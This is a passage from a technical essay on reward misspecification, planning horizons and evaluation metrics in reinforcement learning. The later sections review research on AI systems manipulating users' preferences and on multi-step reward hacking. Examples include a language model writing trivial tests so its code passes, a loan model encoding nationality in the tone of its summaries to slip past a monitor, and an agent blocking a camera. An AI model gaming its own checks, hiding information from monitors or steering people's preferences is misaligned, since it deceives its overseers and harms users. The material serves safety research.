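People seem to discount hyperbolically, so this matters in practice. In an example from the same paper, buying a gym membership costs 1, exercising one step later costs 16, and the benefit a step after that is worth 30. With weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3 for the three steps, the plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1, so the person buys the membership. Once they are at the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1, so they go home. To explain this, an observer who assumes geometric discounting and counts going home as 0 has to suppose that the person doesn't mind paying for a membership they never use.

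### A slightly wrong discount factor

An observer needs a behavioural model, meaning a rule that links a person's reward to what they do. Three are common:

- Optimality: the person always takes a best action.
- Boltzmann rationality: the probability of an action is proportional to e^(βQ\*(s,a)), so better actions are likelier, and a larger β means fewer mistakes.
- Maximal causal entropy: the person maximises their return plus a bonus for keeping their choices random.

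In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) ask which errors in these models an observer can tolerate. They call a model robust to an error if every reward that explains the behaviour under the model has the same optimal policies as the true reward. The model must also be able to explain whatever behaviour the person produces, and must give the right answer when there is no error. A single counterexample makes a model "not robust", so an observer using such a model may still infer the right reward but has no guarantee of doing so.

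Their theorem on discounting shows that if a model predicts the same behaviour before and after potential-based shaping, it is not robust to an error in the discount factor, however small, unless actions never affect the next state. This applies to all three common models, because shaping shifts the values of all actions in a state by the same amount.

The guarantee fails in the corridor when, for example, the person discounts at 0.96 but the observer assumes 0.95. Suppose the person walks. The original reward explains this choice, but so does the same reward with 760 added for the first walk and 800 subtracted for the second, because 760 − 0.95 × 800 = 0. (This is shaping with a potential of 800 in the second cell.) At the person's real discount factor, the two amounts don't cancel, since 760 − 0.96 × 800 = −8. Walking is then worth 0.49 and the coin 1, so an agent that maximizes the modified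 reward at γ = 0.96 takes the coin.

Limiting the size of rewards doesn't help an observer who assumes optimal behaviour, because dividing every reward by 80 brings them all within ±10 and leaves the same actions optimal. Knowing where the rewards are does help. If only the coin and the prize can carry rewards, the observer concludes from the walk that the prize is worth at least 1.23 times as much as the coin. The correct bound at γ = 0.96 is 1.18, so here a small error in the discount causes only a small error in the bound.

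Skalse and Abate also point out that the theorem may not hold when the observer can narrow down the possible rewards. Their example is a task with a single rewarded transition, where they say the discount no longer affects which policies are optimal. This is true when transitions are deterministic, but it can fail when they are random. In the queue of cars, the exit gives the only reward, yet a driver at the last slot should wait at γ = 0.95 and overtake at γ = 0.7.

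The theorem requires exact agreement because the 2023 framework only groups rewards by whether they have the same optimal policies. A reward that leads to one harmless mistake therefore fails the test just as badly as one that is wrong everywhere. Skalse and Abate acknowledged this, and presumed that a nearly correct discount factor would lead to similar optimal policies.

### How large the error can be

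*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), their next paper, reaches a less reassuring conclusion. It uses a measure called STARC to score the distance between two rewards from 0 to 1. STARC first removes differences that don't affect how policies rank, such as shaping and scale, then compares what remains. The distance is 0 if the two rewards rank all policies the same way and 1 if they rank them in opposite order. A small distance limits how much an agent can lose under one reward by pursuing the other.

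They prove that with any error in the discount factor, the observer can't guarantee a distance below 0.5. Almost all rewards lie about 0.5 from any given reward, so a reward chosen at random would typically be roughly as close. Making the error smaller doesn't improve the guarantee, because a larger potential can always compensate for the smaller error. If the person in the corridor discounts at 0.951 instead of 0.96, a potential of 7,200 in the second cell is enough to make the coin look better.

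This is a worst case, and a learning algorithm may never output such a strange reward. If the observer has good reason to think that the true reward belongs to a set of likely rewards, and the algorithm chooses from that set, then only counterexamples within the set matter. Skalse and Abate regard this as a possible way around the theorem, but it requires that the set actually contain the true reward.

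An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality can be wrong about β, which governs how often the person makes mistakes, and still recover the correct ranking of policies. An error in the discount factor does more harm, and an observer of people is likely to make at least a slight one because estimates of how steeply people discount vary widely.

### Choosing the horizon together with the reward

If the observer only wants to copy the behaviour, a wrong horizon can be an advantage. Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2025), in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider a learner that sees n state-action pairs from an expert who acts optimally with discount factor γ₀. The learner picks a reward and a discount factor γ no larger than γ₀, and then follows the policy that is optimal for that pair. With probability at least 1 − p, according to their theorem, the loss under the expert's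 own reward and discount is at most

(2R_max/(1−γ)²) √(ln(|S|N_γ/p) / 2n) + R_max [1/(1−γ₀) − 1/(1−γ)]

Here N_γ is the number of policies that are optimal at γ under some admissible reward. The bound has the same two parts as Jiang and colleagues' bound for agents that know the reward but have to learn how the task works, except that the square-root term accounts for errors in the inferred reward. A longer horizon therefore magnifies those errors but leaves out less of the future.

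Like theirs, this bound is too loose for choosing γ. With 100 states, 100 demonstrated pairs, γ₀ = 0.99, R_max = 1 and p = 0.05, the bound exceeds 99 for every γ, while the largest possible loss is 100.

The argument behind it also has gaps. Xu and colleagues say that N_γ behaves as it does in the earlier bound, starting at 1 when γ = 0 and rising steeply. But their proof fixes in advance which action has the highest immediate reward in each state, and this isn't known until the reward has been inferred. If the reward can be chosen freely, every policy is optimal for some reward even at γ = 0, namely one that gives 1 for the policy's own actions and 0 for all others. The error bound derived in an appendix to the longer version, *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), also grows with √n, but the theorem needs one that shrinks as n grows.

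A short horizon should also help for a simpler reason. With only a few demonstrations, the learner has to guess the reward in most states, and some guesses will be wrong. At γ = 0.99, a mistaken reward ten steps away keeps 90% of its weight and can draw the agent off course, while at γ = 0.7 it keeps 3%. But if γ is too low, the agent also gives little weight to distant rewards that the learner has inferred correctly, and it has little to guide it in states the expert never visited.

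Xu and colleagues choose γ by cross-validation, a standard way to detect overfitting:

1. Set aside 20% of the demonstrated pairs.
2. Draw 20 discount factors at random between 0 and γ₀.
3. For each one, infer a reward from the other 80% and work out the optimal policy for that reward and discount factor.
4. Keep the reward and discount factor whose policy disagrees least often with the expert on the pairs set aside.

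### Results on four tasks

The experiments used four kinds of grid, with ten random grids of each kind. The agent had nine actions and moved at random 10% of the time.

| Task | Grid | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Gridworld-simple | 10 × 10 | 1 at each of 4 goals |
| Gridworld-hard | 15 × 15 | 1 at each of 6 goals |
| Objectworld-linear | 10 × 10 | 3 or 1 at each of 10 objects, depending on its colour |
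| Objectworld-nonlinear | 10 × 10 | 1, 0 or −1, depending on the colours of nearby objects |

One learner, LP-IRL, uses a linear program to find rewards under which the expert's actions are better than the alternatives. The true discount factor in its tests was 0.99. The other, MaxEnt-IRL, assumes that runs with a higher total reward are exponentially more likely. It uses a horizon cut-off instead of a discount factor, and the true cut-off was 20 steps. The score was the number of states in which the learned policy's action differed from the expert's.

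On all four tasks, and with every amount of data, both learners made the fewest errors with a horizon shorter than the true one. The horizon chosen by cross-validation led to clearly fewer errors than the true horizon, and did almost as well as the best one available, which Xu and colleagues found by training on all the demonstrations and checking the policy in every state. The comparison with the true horizon is the important evidence, because the search covered only discount factors below γ₀ and so could never have chosen the true horizon.

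For LP-IRL, the best discount factor was high with very few demonstrations, fell sharply as their number grew, and then slowly rose. The bound accounts only for the rise, because under it the lowest discount factors are best when data are scarcest. Xu and colleagues suggest that with almost no data the learner will estimate the expert's policy badly at any horizon, so it gains more from extending the few actions it has seen to nearby states. With plentiful data, LP-IRL made few errors even at very low discount factors, because it could copy the expert's action in each state.

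The evidence from MaxEnt-IRL is weaker. For each horizon, Xu and colleagues collected new demonstrations of that length and kept the total number of steps the same. With 100 steps, a horizon of 20 gives five runs and a horizon of 5 gives twenty, each from a random starting point. Shorter horizons therefore gave more varied data, which could explain part of their advantage. The score is also rough for both learners, since choosing a different action from the expert's may reduce the return a lot or not at all.

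### Copying a person and learning what they want

These results don't contradict Skalse and Abate's theorems, which compare the inferred reward alone with the true reward at the same discount factor. The theorems also assume unlimited data, as Skalse and Abate note in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024). Xu and colleagues instead evaluate the policy that the inferred reward and the chosen horizon produce together when data are limited.

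In the corridor, an observer who wrongly assumes five steps of lookahead might infer a prize of 1. An agent that pursues this reward with five steps of lookahead takes the coin, as the person did. The errors in the reward and the horizon cancel. Cross-validation can't detect either error, because a prize of 1 with five steps predicts the same action as a prize of 10 with two steps.

The errors stop cancelling when the task changes. If the corridor shrinks to two cells, the prize comes within the person's lookahead, so they walk, for a value of 9.5. The agent values walking at 0.95, so it still takes the coin. The errors also stop cancelling if a designer combines the inferred reward with a different horizon, for example by giving an agent the prize of 1 and a longer lookahead in the hope that it will make better choices for the person than they would make themselves.

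A designer who wants to copy behaviour in a fixed task can therefore choose the horizon by cross-validation, and should pair the reward with that horizon. To learn what the person wants, the designer needs other evidence about how far ahead the person looks. Skalse and Abate suggest combining demonstrations with other sources of data, which could include ratings of how much worse one action is than another.

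Varying the task can also help, though not every variation does. Suppose the person walks when the corridor has two cells and takes the coin when it has three. This fits a two-reward lookahead with a prize of 10, but it also fits a long lookahead with a prize between 1.05 and 1.11. Doubling the prize in the three-cell corridor would distinguish the two, because a person with a long lookahead would start to walk, while one who counts only two rewards would still take the coin.

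## Estimating the gap from runs that are cut short

A designer can calculate every gap exactly in the corridor and the loop. In larger tasks, the designer has to estimate gaps from runs of the agent, usually without knowing the optimal value, and most runs stop before the agent has received all the rewards. In this section, a run cut after T steps contains T rewards, which corresponds to h = T − 1.

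One way to avoid the first problem is to compare an agent with itself. In *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*, Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2024) restart a simulator many times from the same state, replace the agent's next n actions with random ones, and measure how much reward it loses over the next T steps. When n = 1 and the agent's own policy is the target, this loss is the average gap across all actions. They use it to find the moments when a person should be supervising. In the Atari game Beamrider, the 5% of moments when the agent could tolerate the fewest random actions contained 47% of its losses.

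To choose T, they assume that the expected loss of reward is the same at every step. The steps after the cut then account for a share γ^T of the total loss, so keeping the error to 1% takes 90 steps at γ = 0.95 and 459 at γ = 0.99. The corridor violates this assumption. Under the assumption, a cut after four steps would leave out 81% of the gap of "take", but it changes the gap from 7.145 to −1. A cut after 90 steps is safe in the corridor, but it would miss a prize of 1,000 at step 100, which is worth 5.92 at the start and should outweigh the coin.

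### Adding the value of what remains

An evaluator who knows V\* can correct for the missing rewards. Ouerdane, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Ground-Truth-First Benchmarking of Reinforcement Learning via Converse Optimality*, define a tail-corrected gap for tasks with costs, where V\* is the lowest expected total cost:

Gap_T = (E[c₀ + γc₁ + … + γ^(T−1)c_(T−1) + γ^T V\*(s_T)] − V\*(s₀)) / (|V\*(s₀)| + ε)

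The term γ^T V\*(s_T) is the cost that an optimal agent would still incur from the state where the run stopped. The small constant ε prevents division by zero. If the problem uses rewards instead of costs, the numerator changes sign.

In the corridor, an optimal agent stopped after two steps has earned nothing, so its uncorrected gap is V\* in the first cell, 8.145. The agent is now in the third cell, where V\* is 9.025. The correction adds the discounted value of that cell, 0.95² × 9.025 = 8.145, which reduces the gap to zero.

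The table compares this agent with two others in the corridor with quitting, one that takes the coin and one that walks twice and then quits. All runs stop after two steps, and the figures are not divided by V\*(s₀).

| Loss measured as | Always walks | Takes the coin | Walks twice, then quits |
|---|---|---|---|
| V\*(s₀) minus the rewards so far | 8.145 | 7.145 | 8.145 |
| The same, with the tail correction | 0 | 7.145 | 0 |
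| Shortfall from the optimal policy's first two rewards | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Policy gap over two steps | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| True long-run loss | 0 | 7.145 | 8.145 |

Without the correction, the agent that takes the coin looks better than the optimal one. The correction fixes this but gives the third agent a perfect score, because it assumes optimal behaviour after the cut. In expectation, the numerator is the discounted sum of the long-run losses δ\*(s,a) from the actions taken so far, so it cannot exceed the true loss. It omits γ^T times the expected loss from s_T onwards. This omitted term shrinks as runs get longer and stays within the truncation bound given earlier. For the agent that quits, one more step captures the whole loss.

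The third row is a reference that Ouerdane and colleagues propose for tasks where the agent can't observe the full state. They compare the agent's truncated cost with the optimal policy's. An optimal agent again scores zero, but an agent that takes an early reward at the expense of later ones can appear to beat it. Their regret measure has a similar weakness because, as defined, it compares the immediate cost of the agent's action with that of the optimal action in the same state. In the corridor, it also gives −1 for taking the coin.

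The tail correction is wrong for a task that really ends where the run is cut short, just as a non-zero final potential is wrong for such a task in reward shaping. The policy gap is the right measure in this case.

### Building tasks around a known optimum

The correction requires V\*, which is infeasible to compute in most tasks with many continuous variables. *Benchmarking Reinforcement Learning via Stochastic Converse Optimality* (2026) and the work of Ouerdane and colleagues avoid this computation by choosing V\* first and then constructing a task with V\* as its optimal value function. This method is called converse optimality.

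In a one-dimensional example, an agent has to bring a position s to zero. Each step costs s² + 2a², where a is the agent's push, and the next position is f(s) + a. There is no discounting. The designer wants to find an f for which V\*(s) = 2s². With this V\*, the best push is −f(s)/2 for any f, which makes the total cost s² + f(s)². This equals 2s² if f(s) is either s or −s. So f either leaves the position where it is or flips it to the other side of zero, and the designer can choose separately for every distance from zero. In both cases, an optimal agent halves its distance from zero at each step.

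With more dimensions, the designer can choose a rotation that varies from state to state, so the motion can be complicated while V\* stays simple. Random disturbances add only a constant to V\* if they have zero mean and a fixed finite variance and are independent over time. Only the evaluator has access to V\*.

### What the benchmark found

Ouerdane and colleagues report results for five standard neural-network learners. PPO and A2C learn only from their latest behaviour, while SAC, TD3 and DDPG also reuse stored experience. No learner was best in every test. TD3 came closest to the optimum on a jointed arm with random starting positions, but PPO came closest by a wide margin when the arm always started from the same position. PPO was also near the optimum on a vehicle with delayed controls and runs of 700 steps, while the other four were far from it.

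The next table gives the excess cost as a multiple of the optimal cost, with 95% intervals. In the drone task, the agent's commands pass through a nonlinear actuator and gusts disturb the flight. In the switching tasks, the optimal action can jump when the state crosses a line.

| Learner | Drone | Switching tasks |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.59 (0.47 to 0.74) | 5.14 (2.06 to 8.23) |
| SAC | 0.61 (0.48 to 0.76) | 1.05 (0.73 to 1.36) |
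| TD3 | 0.76 (0.62 to 0.93) | 5.04 (3.05 to 7.03) |
| A2C | 1.44 (1.16 to 1.76) | 12.97 (0 to 26.47) |
| DDPG | 2.18 (1.85 to 2.53) | 1.18 (0.80 to 1.55) |

An ordinary benchmark would have ranked SAC first on the switching tasks without showing that it incurred about twice the necessary cost. DDPG ranked last on the drone but second on the switching tasks. Ouerdane and colleagues attribute the ranking on the switching tasks partly to the short training run of 30,000 steps, which favours learners that reuse old data.

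The figures for the switching tasks are less reliable than those for the drone. The learners acted in 0.05-second steps, while V\* is for the continuous version of each task. One of the five configurations also doesn't meet the condition that guarantees V\*. The text excludes this configuration from the results, but the caption of the results table includes it.

A known optimum also makes results comparable across tasks. Ouerdane and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that trained PPO on 160 generated tasks, half with one rule for updating the network's weights and half with another. The variance of the cost relative to the optimum differed between the two groups by a factor of 2.6. According to the test used, this was far more than chance would explain, but that test can mislead when a few runs go very badly.

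These experiments hold the reward fixed and test learners. A designer could use the same tasks to test rewards by training agents on a redesigned reward and measuring their tail-corrected gap under the original. As Ouerdane and colleagues caution, success in constructed tasks doesn't show that an agent is ready for real ones.

### Rating short segments against an expert

Where nobody knows V\*, the value estimates of a well-trained agent can take its place. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, needed simulated human ratings of short segments of behaviour, at most 50 steps long. In an appendix, they explore rating a segment of H steps by its optimality gap:

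Δ = V_e(s₀) − (r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ^(H−1)r_(H−1) + γ^H V_e(s_H))

V_e is the value that an expert agent, trained on the true reward, assigns to a state. A segment that does better than the expert's estimate has a negative gap. Metz and colleagues averaged the gaps over four experts because individual estimates were too high or too low. They also argue that ratings based on these gaps resemble human ones, since people tend to judge behaviour relative to their expectations.

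Metz and colleagues state that Δ equals the expected regret of the segment if the expert is optimal and the task has a fixed length. This is true only if regret includes rewards lost later because of the segment's actions. In their proof, they start from the reward lost within the segment, but then use the value of the state the agent reached instead of the value of the state an optimal agent would have reached. In the undiscounted corridor, taking the coin has a Δ of 9, even though it earns 1 more than walking does in the first two steps. In a task of fixed length, V_e must also depend on the time left.

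When a task involves chance, the gap of a single segment partly reflects luck. In the queue of cars without discounting, a driver who overtakes at the last slot has a gap of 1 after a crash and 0 after getting through, the same as a driver who waits. Overtaking is a mistake, but this shows only in its average gap over many attempts, which is 0.1.

The usual way to simulate ratings is to add up the rewards within each segment. For the simulated walking robots in the study, this gives nearly the same ratings as the optimality gap. Their tasks have no fixed end, and the expert's value function V_e is similar for almost all states except those in which the robot has failed badly. The difference V_e(s₀) − γ^H V_e(s_H) is therefore nearly constant across segments, so the gap varies mainly with the rewards in between.

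The two methods should differ more when rewards are sparse. In the corridor with quitting, an agent that walks twice and one that walks once and then quits both earn 0 in two steps, but their gaps are 0 and 8.145. Metz and colleagues noted the same advantage in environments such as Atari games, where segments typically contain few rewards. But their main experiments used discounted segment returns and included no Atari games, so they don't show whether gap-based ratings train better agents.

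### Comparing rewards without training an agent

A designer has to check a reward learned from such ratings. Metz and colleagues found that the obvious check, correlating its values with those of the true reward, predicted the trained agent's performance poorly. In one task, agents trained on rewards that had little correlation with the true one performed nearly as well as the expert. Shaping is one possible reason, because it can change the reward at every step without changing which policy is best.

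The EPIC distance, which Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, removes shaping before it compares two rewards. The first step replaces each reward R(s,a,s′) with

R(s,a,s′) + E[γR(s′,A,S′) − R(s,A,S′) − γR(S,A,S′)]

where the evaluator draws the states S and S′ and the action A at random, independently of one another. If a designer adds a potential to R, the extra terms cancel. The second step computes the correlation ρ between the two resulting rewards over a sample of transitions. The distance is √((1−ρ)/2), which is 0 for rewards that differ only by shaping and scale, and at most 1.

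Gleave and colleagues prove that an agent that optimises reward B instead of reward A loses, under A, at most

16K ‖R_A‖₂ D / (1−γ)

where D is the EPIC distance and ‖R_A‖₂ measures the typical size of A's rewards. The constant K is large if the sample rarely includes transitions that the optimal policies often make. The bound applies even if the task's transition rule changes, but it is loose. With the corridor's six states (counting the end), two actions, γ = 0.95 and a uniform sample, K can be as high as 72, and the factor multiplying ‖R_A‖₂ D is then 23,040. The distance would have to be far below 0.001 for the bound to say anything useful.

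The experimental evidence is more encouraging. Gleave and colleagues learned rewards for a maze and then moved a wall. Agents trained on the true reward scored −6.0 in the original maze and −6.1 in the altered one. A reward learned from preferences was at a distance of 0.05 from the true reward, and agents trained on it scored nearly as well, with −6.6 and −7.0. A reward inferred from demonstrations was at a distance of 0.55. Agents trained on it scored −28.5 in the altered maze, but they scored −6.9 in the original, so training there would not have revealed the fault.

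EPIC can't detect a fault that depends on the horizon, because its theory assumes an infinite-horizon discounted task. It gives a distance of 0 between the corridor's original reward and the version shaped with V\*, but only the shaped version makes a short-sighted agent walk. The two rewards can also have different optimal policies if the task actually ends early.

Another test compares how two rewards rank whole runs. In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL without Environment Sampling*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) use the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. For pairs of runs that start in the same state, this is the fraction that the two rewards rank in the same order minus the fraction they rank in opposite order. A score of 1 means complete agreement and −1 complete reversal. In their method, language models propose features for the reward, and the weights come from preferences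 between imagined runs. In an insulin-dosing task of 5,760 steps, the method scored 0.85 when a language model supplied the preferences from a written description of the goals, compared with 0.27 for a reward that a language model wrote directly from the same description.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues decided against testing each reward by the performance of its optimal policies because training any policy in their tasks takes a lot of computation, and long horizons and continuous states make finding an optimal one infeasible. They also prefer a measure that accounts for all the runs, not just the best ones.

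The score can miss errors at the top of the ranking, which matter because training pushes an agent toward whatever its reward ranks highest. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use 500 runs to compute the score. If a learned reward ranks the worst of these runs first and the other 499 in the correct order, it still scores 0.992. The runs also come from agents in training on the true reward, which were not trained to find behaviour that only the learned reward favours.

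The score can also depend on where the runs stop, because each run's shaped total includes the potential of its final state. With complete runs, the corridor's original and shaped rewards both rank the prize above the coin, so the score is 1. If the evaluator stops the runs after two steps, the original reward ranks the coin above walking, but the shaped reward ranks walking above the coin, so the score is −1.

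Complete runs are the right choice for comparing how two reward functions rank behavior over the whole task, but their totals don't show when the rewards arrive. A designer whose agent counts only four rewards could instead rank the runs by their first four rewards under the candidate and by their complete totals under the true reward. If the corridor's original reward is the true one, this comparison gives the original a score of −1 as a candidate and the shaped version a score of 1.

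## Influence on people and multi-step reward hacking as the horizon grows

In the corridor, a longer horizon helped because the agent needed it to account for the prize beyond the coin. But harmful plans can also take several steps to produce reward, and an agent that counts reward over more steps will find them. The loop's reward, which supports the target action only at h = 0, is a small example. More serious ones arise when a system can influence the people who judge it or tamper with the checks that determine its reward.

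### People whose preferences the system can change

Carroll and colleagues model a person whose reward function can change, whereas most methods for fitting an AI system to a person's preferences assume one fixed reward function. Their model includes the person's cognitive state θ, which covers whatever affects their judgements, such as preferences, beliefs and mood. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ, and the system's actions can change θ as well as the outside world.

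In one of their examples, Bob dislikes conspiracy theories. If a recommender shows him one, he rates it −100, but it turns him into a believer who rates each later one +100. Suppose leaving him alone earns 0. A recommender that keeps showing him theories earns a total of −100 over one step (h = 0), 0 over two (h = 1) and 100 over three (h = 2). If the target policy is to leave Bob alone, the policy gap is zero at h = 0 and h = 1, and 100 at h = 2.

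In another example, Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it, and an assistant can encourage him to take it up. Before designing a reward for such cases, someone has to decide which version of the person should judge the outcome. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives:

| Objective | How it scores the system | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | each step by the person's judgement at that moment | makes it pay to convert Bob |
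| Final | every step by the person's judgement at the end | ignores earlier objections, so converting Bob pays even over one step |
| Initial | every step by the person's judgement at the start | can hold people to old preferences, and favours pushing Derek into poetry |
| Natural shifts | each step by the judgement the person would have had without the system | rules out improving on that course, and also favours pushing Derek |
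| Constrained real-time | as real-time, but the system must not alter how the person develops | often permits only inaction |
| Myopic | the next step only, by the person's present judgement | misses later harm and limits what the system can do |
| Privileged | every step by one judgement that the designer selects | the designer has to select the right one |
| ParetoUD | every version of the person must do at least as well as under inaction, and no version can gain further without another losing | often permits only inaction |

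They conclude that each objective either permits undesirable influence in some cases or is too cautious to be useful.

### Influence that pays between six and fifteen steps

A worked example in the paper's appendix uses the real-time objective without discounting. Leaving the person alone gives a reward of 1 at every step. Influencing them gives a reward of −10 at steps 0 and 1, before their preferences change. The changed person then gives a reward of 9 at step 2, 8 at step 3, and one less at each later step, so the rewards eventually turn negative. The system must repeat its first action for the rest of the interaction, so there are only two plans to compare.

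With "leave alone" as the target action, the gaps are:

| h | Rewards counted | Total for leaving alone | Total for influencing | Gap of "influence" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | −10 | 11 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | −20 | 22 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 5 | 6 | 6 | 10 | −4 |
| 9 | 10 | 10 | 24 | −14 |
| 14 | 15 | 15 | 19 | −4 |
| 15 | 16 | 16 | 15 | 1 |

A designer who tests this reward over five or sixteen steps will find nothing wrong, but a system that runs for ten steps will influence the person.

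Discounting gives a different result from a hard cut-off. If the interaction never ends, the gap of "influence" is γ/(1−γ)² − 10/(1−γ) + 21 + 20γ, which is never below about 7. At γ = 0.833, where the soft horizon is six steps, the gap is 7.7, but a hard cut-off after six steps gives −4. The discounted sum includes the growing losses that come later, and they outweigh the gains in the middle.

The example also shows the three ways that Carroll and colleagues say a longer horizon affects influence. Over one step, the system can't change the person. Over two to five steps it can, but it doesn't have time to recover the cost. From six steps on it has enough time, until the long-term losses catch up at sixteen.

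Carroll and colleagues study deterministic tasks with finitely many states, in which the person has two possible cognitive states and can't change back after leaving the first. They prove that if the system can earn a higher long-run average reward from the changed person than it could from the unchanged one, every optimal policy over a long enough horizon changes the person. This holds however much reward the system loses while making the change, because a longer horizon spreads that loss over more steps.

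### Short horizons do not remove the incentive

Clickbait shows the opposite pattern. A misleading headline gets a click now but makes the reader trust the recommender less, which lowers later rewards. Its gap is negative at h = 0 and positive at longer horizons. Carroll and colleagues note that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. They also warn that a horizon long enough to remove the incentive for clickbait may be long enough to create an incentive to get people addicted.

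The results also depend on whether H is the length of the interaction or the system's lookahead in an interaction that continues:

| Case and objective | Interaction ends after H steps | System looks H steps ahead and replans |
|---|---|---|
| Clickbait, real-time | honest news until the last step, then clickbait | always clickbait at H = 1, always news at H > 1 |
| Derek, final | encourages him until the last step, then stops | never encourages him at H = 1, always does at H > 1 |
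| Derek, initial | encourages him throughout | encourages him while he is ambitious, stops once he is unhappy |

The first two rows differ because a system that replans never reaches its last step, as in Last Moment. The third differs because a system that replans takes Derek's current judgement as the new "initial" one, so his unhappiness starts to count, while a fixed-length interaction keeps using the judgement he began with. A designer who tests the initial-reward objective over short episodes could therefore reject it for a fault that a replanning system wouldn't have.

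Carroll and colleagues conclude that no choice of horizon is guaranteed to remove every incentive to influence people. Even a one-step system, which counts only one reward, publishes clickbait and encourages Derek. It may also perform unacceptably badly, and it has no incentive to attempt anything whose benefits arrive slowly. For a tutor or a therapy chatbot, slow, beneficial influence may be the main purpose.

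These small cases and their numbers are invented. They prove that each kind of failure is possible, but can't show how often a real recommender would meet the conditions for it.

### Replacing the agent's foresight with an overseer's

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), which keeps the horizon short and has an overseer look ahead instead of the agent. The method targets multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high return through an undesired plan that needs at least two steps.

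Where ordinary reinforcement learning counts all later rewards, MONA picks the action that maximises

r_I(s,a) + r_A(s,a)

Here r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the action helps with the rest of the task. In training, the agent still acts through whole episodes. The algorithm then splits each episode into single steps, adds the approval to each step's reward, and makes an ordinary policy update on these steps, so a reward at step 2 never reinforces the action at step 1.

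Setting the discount factor to zero also cuts off later rewards, but doesn't replace them with anything. In the corridor, an agent with γ = 0 takes the coin. Under MONA, the agent walks if the overseer expects this to lead to the prize and gives walking an approval more than 1 higher than the coin's. A discount factor between 0 and 1 gives the agent some foresight, but an exploit with a large enough reward can then be worth pursuing however distant it is.

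Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA's formula resembles the one Cheng and colleagues use for heuristic guidance at λ = 0. But the substitute rewards for planners with a short lookahead were meant to recover the plan that a longer lookahead would find, while MONA is meant to exclude such a plan if the overseer wouldn't see its merit.

As with heuristic guidance, if approval equals the optimal value of the next state, MONA learns an optimal policy for the original reward. But if the original reward has an exploit, that optimal value includes the reward from the exploit, and MONA will learn to use it. To be safe, approval must therefore reflect what the overseer understands and wants, which may differ from an accurate forecast of the reward.

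### The camera and the two boxes

The simplest test is Camera Dropbox, a 4 × 4 grid with two boxes and a hole. Pushing a box into the hole gives a reward of 1, and each step gives −0.01. The designer wants one box in the hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box entering the hole, but the agent can block the camera with a box and then push both boxes in.

Suppose the honest route takes four moves, while the hack delivers its boxes on moves 10 and 16. The h-step gap tests only one departure from the target policy, and this hack needs several. If the agent instead carries the hack through, the honest plan's lead is:

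| h | Honest total | Hack total | Gap of the hack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | same as the hack | same as the honest plan | 0 |
| 3 | 0.96 | −0.04 | 1.00 |
| 9 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.06 |
| 15 | 0.96 | 1.84 | −0.88 |

With a very short horizon, the reward gives the agent no guidance. With a medium one it favours the honest plan, and with a long one it favours the hack. Farquhar and colleagues found the same three ranges when they planned with horizons from 1 to 50 steps. Accurate approval let even a one-step agent complete the task honestly. As they added noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to perform well, but at least one horizon still gave good results without hacking.

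A designer can't count on finding that middle range. When Farquhar and colleagues changed the grid so that blocking the camera took two or three boxes instead of one, longer horizons became safe. But a designer who doesn't know what the hack is can't know how many steps it takes, so Farquhar and colleagues advise a conservative guess.

A longer horizon doesn't always produce a better score. In one small example task, a one-step agent happens to take the best route and earns 91, while a two-step agent earns −91.

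### Tests and loan applications

The other two environments have two steps each and use the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash. In the first, the model writes ten tests for a programming problem and then writes code to pass them. Another model scores the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they cover. The code's reward depends mainly on the share of the model's own tests that it passes. Farquhar and colleagues had to prompt the model to be a "bad programmer" because it was already too good at such problems to improve much.

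With ordinary training, the model learned to write easy tests. When asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using an already sorted list, and submitted code that returned its input unchanged. When trained with MONA, it wrote more varied tests and code that sorted the list.

Yet easy tests earn at least as much at the first step as varied ones, since they are easier to get right. The optimality gap for writing them is therefore about zero at h = 0, and MONA's reward doesn't discourage them. The model avoided them because MONA added no incentive to write them. A model that already had a habit of writing easy tests might well keep it.

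In the loan environment, the model is meant to summarise an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject it from the summary alone. A correct decision earns 1 and a wrong one −1. The data are rigged so that nationality always predicts the right decision and cash flow predicts it 70% of the time. The best average score without using nationality is therefore 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. A monitor deducts a penalty p, between 0 and 1, for references to nationality in the summary.

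If the second step can use a hint about nationality, and both rewards count equally, the gap of dropping the hint is p at h = 0 and p − 0.6 at h = 1. A hint that reduces the first reward by less than 0.6 therefore increases the total over two steps. Ordinary training found hints that barely reduced the first reward. The model described the same finances in a more negative tone when the applicant was English than when the applicant was Welsh.

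Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, gives exact rates for a neural-network version of the camera task. The original study reports most of its other results as curves:

| Environment | Ordinary training | MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Tests and code | higher score on its own tests, poor on held-out tests | lower score on its own tests, better on held-out tests |
| Loan decisions | well above 0.4, and worse when only the nationality is changed | about 0.4, unaffected by the change |
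| Camera, neural network | 91.5% hacking, 7.7% intended behaviour | 0.0% hacking, 99.9% intended behaviour |

In the loan task, the average monitor penalty ended below 0.002 under both methods, so a designer watching only the monitor would have seen no difference between them. The monitor may also have had little effect on the result. In one run, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the sign of the penalty, which rewarded mentions of nationality, and the ordinary agent still hid the information in the tone. They think the model already tended not to mention nationality before training.

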